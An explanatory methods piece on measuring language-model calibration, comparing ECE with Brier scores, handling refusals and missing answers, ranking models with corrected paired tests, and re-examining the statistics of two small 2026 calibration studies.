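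For example, two methods might measure confidence in the same 200 answers, of which 160 are right. The first method gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. The second gives 0.95 to 100 answers, of which 92 are right, and 0.75 to the other 100, of which 68 are right.

| Measure | Always 0.80 | 0.95 or 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.003 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.014 |
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.160 |
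| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.149 |

The constant confidence has the better ECE, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. Someone with time to check 100 answers would find 32 of the 40 mistakes by checking those with a confidence of 0.75. With the constant confidence, they could only pick answers at random and would find about 20.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on combining several classifiers, calls this kind of constant confidence "absurd" and uses it to show that uninformative models can minimise ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that accuracy and ECE together can't reveal this problem, though many papers report little besides these two metrics.

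The Brier score is an average over questions, so the paired procedure works for it directly. In the example, the second measure's score is better by 0.0115, with a 95% interval of ±0.009. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give an interval of ±0.048, which is about five times as wide and includes zero.

Small samples inflate resolution, because chance makes accuracy vary between bins even if the confidences carry no information. With 200 answers, ten bins and 80% accuracy, chance alone produces an average resolution of about 0.007, half the second measure's resolution. Chance raises the reliability term by a similar amount, so the two effects nearly cancel in the Brier score.

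### Three confidence measures on 842 matched answers

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same conflict between ECE and the Brier score in real data. They measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions in three ways. The first was the model's choice of one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which they converted to probabilities. The second was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. The third was agreement among ten sampled answers. They then adjusted all three measures to match accuracy on separate questions.

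They predicted in advance that agreement would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst. On the full test data, the best and worst ECEs differed by only 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027. But each measure was available for a different set of questions, so they also compared them on the 842 answers that had all three measures. Only 28% of these answers were right.

| Measure | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
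|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the ECE of stated confidence, but twice the resolution and a better Brier score. Stated confidence had a lower ECE because, after the adjustment, it stayed close to average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50. The ECE of stated confidence is also not far above the noise floor, which is about 0.025 for 842 answers spread over five bins. The probe's ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.050 when the researchers used 15 bins instead of ten.

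Ghosh and colleagues give no interval for the difference of 0.025 in Brier scores between stated confidence and agreement, but they report that the difference between the two confidences had a standard deviation of 0.114. On any question, the two Brier scores can differ by at most twice the difference in confidence. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval is therefore no wider than ±0.015, and the difference in Brier scores is unlikely to be due to chance. The answers may not be fully independent, because several models answered questions from the same sets.

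Comparing two measures of confidence in the same answers can take very few questions, because the model's accuracy is the same for both and cancels when one gap between confidence and accuracy is subtracted from the other. If the per-question difference between the two measures has a standard deviation of 0.114, detecting a 5-point difference in mean confidence takes about 41 questions. Finding out which mean is closer to the model's accuracy still takes hundreds.

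### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to answer or give a confidence that the evaluator's software can't read. If they do this more often on hard questions, the way the evaluator handles missing answers can make equally calibrated models score differently.

Suppose two models would behave identically if both answered all 200 four-option questions. Each would have 85% confidence and 80% accuracy on the 160 easier questions, and 70% confidence and 40% accuracy on the 40 harder ones. Model B answers every question, but model A gives no usable answer to the 40 harder ones.

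| Treatment | A's gap (points) | B's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| If A had answered everything | +10 | +10 |
| Drop A's missing answers | +5 | +10 |
| Score A's missing answers at chance (25% confidence, 25% accuracy) | +4 | +10 |
| Keep only questions both models answered | +5 | +5 |

Dropping the missing answers makes A look better calibrated, because A skipped the questions on which it would have been most overconfident. Scoring them at chance adds 40 perfectly calibrated guesses that A never made, which moves A's gap even closer to zero. Keeping only the questions both models answered gives a fair comparison here, but it halves both gaps and doesn't measure calibration on hard questions.

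The last method can also be unfair. Suppose the 40 questions that are hard for B are different from the ones that are hard for A. Removing the questions A skipped then removes only questions that are easy for B, so B's gap rises to +11 while A's stays at +5.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports the share of readable confidences for each model, dataset and prompt, and leaves out any combination where that share is below 80%. Model A would just pass this cutoff. On a hard ten-option exam, the models that passed stated confidences 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Missing answers can't explain a gap that large, because even if a fifth of the answers were missing and all of them would have been right with zero confidence, the gap would still be at least 28 points.

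Few results are that clear. In the example, A's gap over all 200 questions could be anywhere from −16 to +24 points, depending on the missing answers. An evaluator can narrow this range by asking the unanswered questions again, up to a fixed number of attempts, and by publishing the number of missing answers for each model and category.

Evaluators need to count refusals separately, because declining to answer may be the right response. They also can't assume that a refusal means low confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues let models pass on a question to avoid a penalty for a wrong answer, the models passed 27% of the time on questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence in another format.

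### A medical examination

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) treated accuracy and calibration very differently. It tested models on 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and English, and on 52 diagnostic cases. Several of the models, including Jev, return a probability for each option without writing any text. The main comparison was with GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary language model that wrote its probabilities as text.

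The accuracy comparison used an exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In Spanish, there were 11 such questions, and GPT-6 Sol got all of them right. If the models were equally accurate, each question would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance of all 11 favouring the same one would be 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.001. Holm's correction for ten comparisons raises this to 0.005. Jev's accuracy was 6.4 points lower, with a paired bootstrap interval of 2.9 to 10.5 points.

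The same study reports ECE as a descriptive measure, without intervals. Jev's ECE was 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English. Clef, another model of the same kind, had an ECE of 0.035 in Spanish and 0.034 in English. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences like Jev's would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 on 172 questions, so these figures can't show that Jev is better calibrated than Clef, or better calibrated in English than in Spanish.

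On the 52 diagnostic cases, Jev was 16 points overconfident and GPT-6 Sol was 4 points overconfident. The interval for the 12-point difference is about ±17 points if the two models' errors are unrelated and ±12 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, so 52 cases are too few to separate the models. Microsoft-Decision-1 was 33 points overconfident, which is clearly different from GPT-6 Sol. Madrid-García and colleagues warn that estimates from 52 cases are imprecise. They published the responses to the examination questions, so anyone can run the paired calibration comparison on those.

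The study handled failed requests well by allowing up to three attempts, and every request eventually produced a valid answer. But a valid answer can still be inconsistent. In 80 of 1,038 examination responses, Qwen3-8B chose one option but gave another a higher probability. Scoring the option it rated most probable instead of the one it chose would have lowered its accuracy in Spanish from 64% to 59%. Evaluators should decide in advance which option counts as the answer.

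### Ranking many models

Fifteen models make 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average.

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one false difference in 19% of simulated studies, and a Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. Among the six real models he compared, whose accuracy ranged from 24% to 29%, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three missed significance in another equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

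He recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, with a repeated-measures analysis of variance that accounts for the difficulty of each question. The same test works for calibration gaps and Brier scores, because both are averages over questions. If the result is significant, the evaluator then compares pairs of models, correcting for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies the correction to every pair, including those the user doesn't plan to report.

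For 105 pairs of models, the Bonferroni multiplier is 3.49 instead of 1.96. Detecting a 5-point difference in calibration gap with 80% power then takes about 1,260 questions at a correlation of 0.5, up from 530 for a single planned comparison.

Studies can easily underestimate how many questions they need to compare models. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) reports that 300 questions are enough to detect a 6-point difference in accuracy between models on a music test. But each comparison used ten random sets of 300, or up to 3,000 questions in total. With only one set of 300, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is about 8 points between two models chosen in advance, or about 11 points after correcting for comparing all 15 pairs of six models.

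A rank interval is the range of plausible ranks for a model, based on the results for all pairs of models. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) explains how to compute it.

1. Test the model against each of the others with paired tests, in both directions.
2. Apply Holm's correction to each direction separately, at 2.5%.
3. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better.
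4. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

If three of the other 14 models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, that model's rank is between 4 and 10. In calibration studies, models are easier to rank by Brier score than by gap, because the model with the lowest gap may be the most underconfident.

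Resampling the questions and recording each model's rank fails when models are tied, because it treats an order observed by chance as real. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, these bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from the corrected tests.

Each of these intervals is valid for one model chosen in advance. To say which model is best after seeing the results, an evaluator needs intervals that hold for all the models at once. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) builds such intervals for ranks using Tukey's procedure, a standard method for comparing every pair of averages. The best model is then among those whose intervals include first place, with at least 95% confidence.

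Rank intervals also depend on whether the ranking is meant to cover subjects beyond those tested. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models by accuracy on 57 exam subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The ranks were clearly separated when they treated all 570,000 results per model as independent. But when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

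They also suggest an indifference margin, such as 2 percentage points, and count one model as better than another only if the data show a difference larger than the margin. This prevents trivial differences from determining the ranks when the question set is very large. With a few hundred questions, it makes the rank intervals even wider, and many models' intervals may cover nearly every rank.

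## Two published small studies re-examined

A paper's summary tables are often enough to work out which of its conclusions the data support. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested how well 15 language models judge their own answers. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 four-option questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
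- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Each model answered every question three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. The table shows results for eight of the models and the volunteer. The ± values are standard deviations across the three runs.

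| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 ± 0.006 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 ± 0.012 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 ± 0.006 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 ± 0.010 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 ± 0.016 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 ± 0.005 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
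| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 ± 0.002 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 ± 0.017 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Much of the design is good. The first author wrote every question by hand and kept the set private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. All four categories use the same answer format, and the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. The paper also includes the full prompt and a rule for refusals.

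An earlier version on the benchmark's website, also called *Confidence Bench*, had 100 questions and harsher scoring, in which a wrong answer at full confidence lost ten times as many points as a right one gained. The human tester scored well above all three models listed there. Because the questions and scoring have changed, comparing the two versions can't show that models have caught up with people.

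### How far apart the Brier scores have to be

The spread across runs again leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 74.5% right in all three runs, so its reported spread for accuracy is zero.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues don't report a standard error over questions, but a reader can calculate an upper limit for it. A squared error s lies between 0 and 1, so s² is never larger than s. If the average of s is the Brier score B, the average of s² is at most B, and the variance is at most B − B². The standard error over 200 questions is therefore at most

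√(B(1 − B)/200)

For a Brier score of 0.103, this limit is 0.021. It also holds for scores averaged over three runs, because each question's average score is still between 0 and 1.

The real standard error is smaller, because it reaches the limit only if the model is fully confident in every answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gets ten questions wrong at 95% confidence, guesses on 50 at 25% confidence and gets 13 of them right, and answers the other 140 correctly at 97% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.094 and its standard error is 0.016, compared with a limit of 0.021.

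The next table compares pairs of models, assuming each model's standard error is at its limit. The last column gives the widest interval that any correlation between the two models' errors could produce.

| Comparison | Difference | Interval if errors are unrelated | If their correlation is 0.5 | Widest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite | 0.264 | ±0.079 | ±0.059 | ±0.109 |
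| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.080 | ±0.068 | ±0.049 | ±0.096 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 High | 0.018 | ±0.062 | ±0.044 | ±0.087 |
| GPT-5 Standard and GPT-5 Low | 0.024 | ±0.066 | ±0.047 | ±0.093 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly worse than Opus 4.6, however the two models' errors are correlated. Sonnet 4.5, with a score of 0.183, is also worse than Opus 4.6 unless their errors are negatively correlated, which would be unusual on shared questions.

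The published figures are not enough to establish the order of the top scores (0.103, 0.105, 0.117 and 0.121). A paired comparison of the models' results on each question could narrow the intervals. But if the standard errors are at their upper limits, the correlation between Opus 4.6's and GPT-5 High's per-question scores would have to be about 0.92 for a difference of 0.018 to be significant. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference that small with 80% power could take as many as 2,400 questions.

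### The most accurate model and the best calibrated

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. By Brier score, this rests on a difference of less than 0.001 between Gemini and Opus 4.6, since both scores round to 0.103. The difference in ECE is larger, at 0.017, but ECE is noisy in a set of this size. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gave just over half its answers at about 97%, 30 of them at 25%, and the rest thinly spread between. With ten bins, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.05. The volunteer's 0.053, the best in the study, is what a perfectly calibrated person might get.

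They also report that five of the 15 models score worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence. By the limits above, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are clearly worse, and after a correction for testing 15 models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is. Claude Opus 4.1, at 0.191, is indistinguishable from the baseline.

A score above 0.1875 doesn't necessarily mean poor calibration, either, because the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that always gives its accuracy, a, as its confidence scores a(1 − a). Sonnet 4 got only 58% right, so it would have scored 0.244 this way. Its actual score of 0.251 is poor mainly because of that low accuracy and because its confidence differed little between right and wrong answers.

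The same problem affects the finding that larger models are better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a better Brier score than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.213 to 0.227), but it is also 9 points more accurate. Pro's ECE is slightly worse (0.198 to 0.188). Only Flash has a better Brier score than it would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. The comparison could be evidence that larger models answer more questions correctly without being better at judging their answers.

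GPT-5 scored slightly better at its standard reasoning effort than at high, and better at both than at low. Because these are settings of one model, their errors are probably strongly correlated. The difference between standard and low was 0.024, but even at a correlation of 0.8, its interval could be as wide as ±0.030. The published scores therefore don't establish this effect, though the data from individual questions might.

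### Fifty unknowable questions

The volunteer answered 14 of the 50 unknowable questions correctly (28%). The Wilson interval runs from 17% to 42%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing but also accuracy well above that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the volunteer as modestly underconfident on these questions, but a score a few points above 25% could easily be chance.

They also report that the better models state 25% confidence on these questions but are right "far more often than one-in-four". Someone guessing at random would get 19 or more right out of 50 about 3% of the time, so a single model chosen in advance would need at least 19 (38%) to show that it beats guessing. The best of 15 models would need 22 (44%). Pooling three runs of one model would appear to lower the 38% threshold to 31% (47 out of 150), but that would be too low if the model tends to repeat its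 guesses.

The paper shows the models' accuracy by category in a chart without listing the numbers, but the totals imply something about Gemini 3.1 Pro. It got 82.7% right overall, an average of 165 out of 200. Even if it answered all 150 other questions correctly, it got at least 15 of the unknowable ones right. Unless it got more than about 96% of the other questions right, it reached the stricter threshold of 22. So at least one model probably did beat guessing, and there are several possible reasons:

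- The model may know something relevant. Someone who has seen pictures of kiosks in Madrid can guess the colour of one better than chance.
- Correct options may be more familiar than wrong ones. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia scored up to 9% above guessing on three sets of factual questions. An advantage of 9 points would give about 17 correct answers out of 50.
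- The options may give away the answer in other ways. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), language models saw only the answer options, without the question. In 11 of 12 cases they did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer.
- The correct answers may be unevenly placed. *Guess where* reports that people writing a single question prefer to put the correct answer in a middle position, by up to 3 or 4 to 1, and people answering one look for it there. A model with the same preference would benefit if the author didn't shuffle the options.
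- The models may share a lucky guess. If most of them choose green whenever a question asks about a colour, a set with many green answers would raise all their scores at once. Agreement among 15 models is therefore not 15 separate pieces of evidence.

Asking the models to choose among the options without seeing the questions would test the second, third and fourth explanations and take very little work.

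A model that correctly states 25% confidence when guessing also gets a worse Brier score when more of its guesses happen to be right. A wrong guess has a squared error of 0.0625, and a right one has 0.5625. Over 200 questions, each additional lucky guess adds 0.0025 to the Brier score, and seven add about as much as the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 High. If a model repeats the same guesses in every run, averaging over runs doesn't reduce this effect.

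### The human score and the refusals

The volunteer's category scores don't match the reported total. The reported accuracies are 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, that makes 132 correct answers out of 200, or 66%, but the reported total is 70.5%, or 141. The difference of nine answers may come from an error in one category, in the total, or in the scoring of some answers.

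Even with the right total, one volunteer can't represent people in general, because someone else might have been far more or less confident. The volunteer could also look things up online, and the paper doesn't say whether the models could, though it describes the conditions for asking about confidence as identical. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, says a report should give the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and any important differences from the test given to the AI.

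ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a model's refusals and unreadable responses as random answers at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would favour models that refuse hard questions. But most refusals were on word-lookup questions, largely because models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, and refusals for that reason don't show how confident the model was.

It is also unclear whether the main results follow the rule. The results table lists n as the number of "non-refused responses", which is 488 out of 600 for GPT-5 Nano. If Nano's Brier score of 0.133 covers only those 488, adding the 112 refusals under the stated rule raises it to about 0.143. The same adjustment raises GPT-5 Low from 0.141 to 0.142, so Low would then score slightly better than Nano. If the published scores already include refusals, Nano's Brier score on the questions it answered was about 0.120.

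### Forty-seven trick questions

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) studied whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident. They wrote 47 questions designed to trap a careless reader and asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B to answer them with four amounts of reasoning, from none to a full solution with a self-check. They ran the same 47 questions three times for each amount, using a different random seed each time. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence.

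| Reasoning | ECE, ± spread across seeds | Calibration gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 ± 0.015 | +49 | 46% |
| Light | 0.104 ± 0.034 | +25 | 73% |
| Medium | 0.050 ± 0.049 | +34 | 65% |
| Heavy | 0.015 ± 0.005 | +25 | 74% |

The paper's theory predicts that ECE falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer. Measured ECE instead rose and then fell, a mismatch the paper acknowledges. It concludes that calibration was worst with light reasoning and advises against short reasoning for tasks such as counting.

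The paper calls its ECE estimates "indicative rather than precise" and says that the values for no reasoning and medium reasoning are indistinguishable. ECE was higher with light reasoning in all three seeds, but the paper doesn't claim that this difference is statistically significant. The agreement across seeds shows only that the result is fairly stable for these 47 questions. The paper calls for a replication with at least 500 questions.

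The paper also warns about missing answers. Of 1,368 responses, only 574 were usable answers to trick questions, and a model may be more likely to give a readable confidence when that confidence is high. The reported results are probably missing fewer answers than these totals suggest. The paper tests a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning, so the five reported combinations of model and reasoning contain at most 47 × 3 × 5 = 705 responses. If all 574 usable answers belong to these, about a fifth are missing. The paper doesn't give the number for each combination, so readers can't tell whether the model answered the same questions at every level of reasoning.

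### An ECE that is too low to be right

More seriously, the reported ECE values are incompatible with the calibration gaps. Errors in different bins don't cancel in ECE, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2019) proves this for the true calibration error, and the same argument applies to any set of bins. With heavy reasoning, the gap is 0.245, but the reported ECE is 0.015. All five reported combinations have this problem, including the one for the larger model. Averaging over three seeds can't explain differences this large.

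The error is probably in the ECE values. Adding the gap to the accuracy gives a mean confidence of 98.4% with heavy reasoning, which matches the figure in the text. One possible cause is that the top bin stops just short of 1.0, so the software leaves out every answer at exactly 100% confidence and the ECE can come out close to zero. All 11 confident mistakes that Hiremath and Hiremath list have a stated confidence of 1.0. Confirming this explanation would require the individual responses.

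Using the gaps instead reverses the main finding. Calibration was worst with no reasoning, when the model was 49 points overconfident. Mean confidence was between 95% and 99% at every level, so reasoning narrowed the gap by raising accuracy. If the model's results at different levels are unrelated, the fall from 49 to 25 points has an interval of about ±19 points, so it is probably real for questions of this kind, unless missing answers caused it. The 9-point rise from light to medium reasoning could easily be due to chance.

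Results from other studies conflict on how reasoning affects calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't reason at length, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence on climate statements rose from 6 to 21 points as its reasoning allowance grew from 0 to 384 tokens. However, the model was predicting how confident experts were in each statement rather than judging its own answers. The gaps in the 47-question study fit the first result better, although Hiremath and Hiremath present their study as evidence that reasoning can harm calibration.

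### The noise floor with 47 questions

Even if the ECE values were correct, they would be too small to show any miscalibration. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives a formula for the average measured ECE, given the true error in each bin. When the true error is zero in every bin, it reduces to the noise-floor formula used earlier.

With 47 independent answers and ten equal-width bins, the noise floor depends heavily on the confidences. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, they fill five bins and the floor is about 0.10. If they are all 0.98, they fill one bin and the floor, calculated exactly, is 0.015. These floors nearly match the highest and lowest values in the study, 0.104 and 0.015. The study's high mean confidences suggest a floor nearer the lower end, but it can't be calculated without the individual confidences.

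Chance can't explain the mismatch between the ECE and the gap. By the same formula, a model that is 24.5 points overconfident, with all 47 answers in one bin, has an average measured ECE of 0.245.

The figure of 0.050 ± 0.049 for medium reasoning is hard to interpret. ECE can't be negative, so three seeds with this average and spread could have values such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.11. A 95% interval based on three values is their average plus or minus about 2.5 times their standard deviation, which is ±0.12 here.

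### What both studies could have reported

Incomplete reporting is common. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 published results for AI models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Both of these studies report more than that, including their prompts or instructions, their sampling temperature and their main limitations. The following items would have let a reader check their conclusions:

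1. A file with one row for each response, giving the model, question number, category, run, confidence, and whether the answer was correct. ConfidenceBench could publish this without revealing its questions. Readers could then run paired comparisons and recompute every score.
2. Standard errors over questions, labelled separately from the spread across runs.
3. The number of questions asked, answered and refused for each model, category and condition, with a statement of which responses each score includes.
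4. Mean confidence, accuracy, the calibration gap and ECE, all computed from the same responses. A reader can then check that the first two give the gap and that ECE is at least as large.
5. The exact bin edges, the treatment of answers at 0 and 100%, the number of answers in each bin, and the noise floor.
6. Category results as numbers with intervals, along with the overall total they should add up to.
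7. How often each answer position is correct, and how well models do when they see only the options.
8. For a human baseline, the number of people, their qualifications, the tools they could use, and how their test differed from the models'.
9. The comparisons planned before grading, the number of comparisons made afterwards, and the smallest difference the study could reliably detect.
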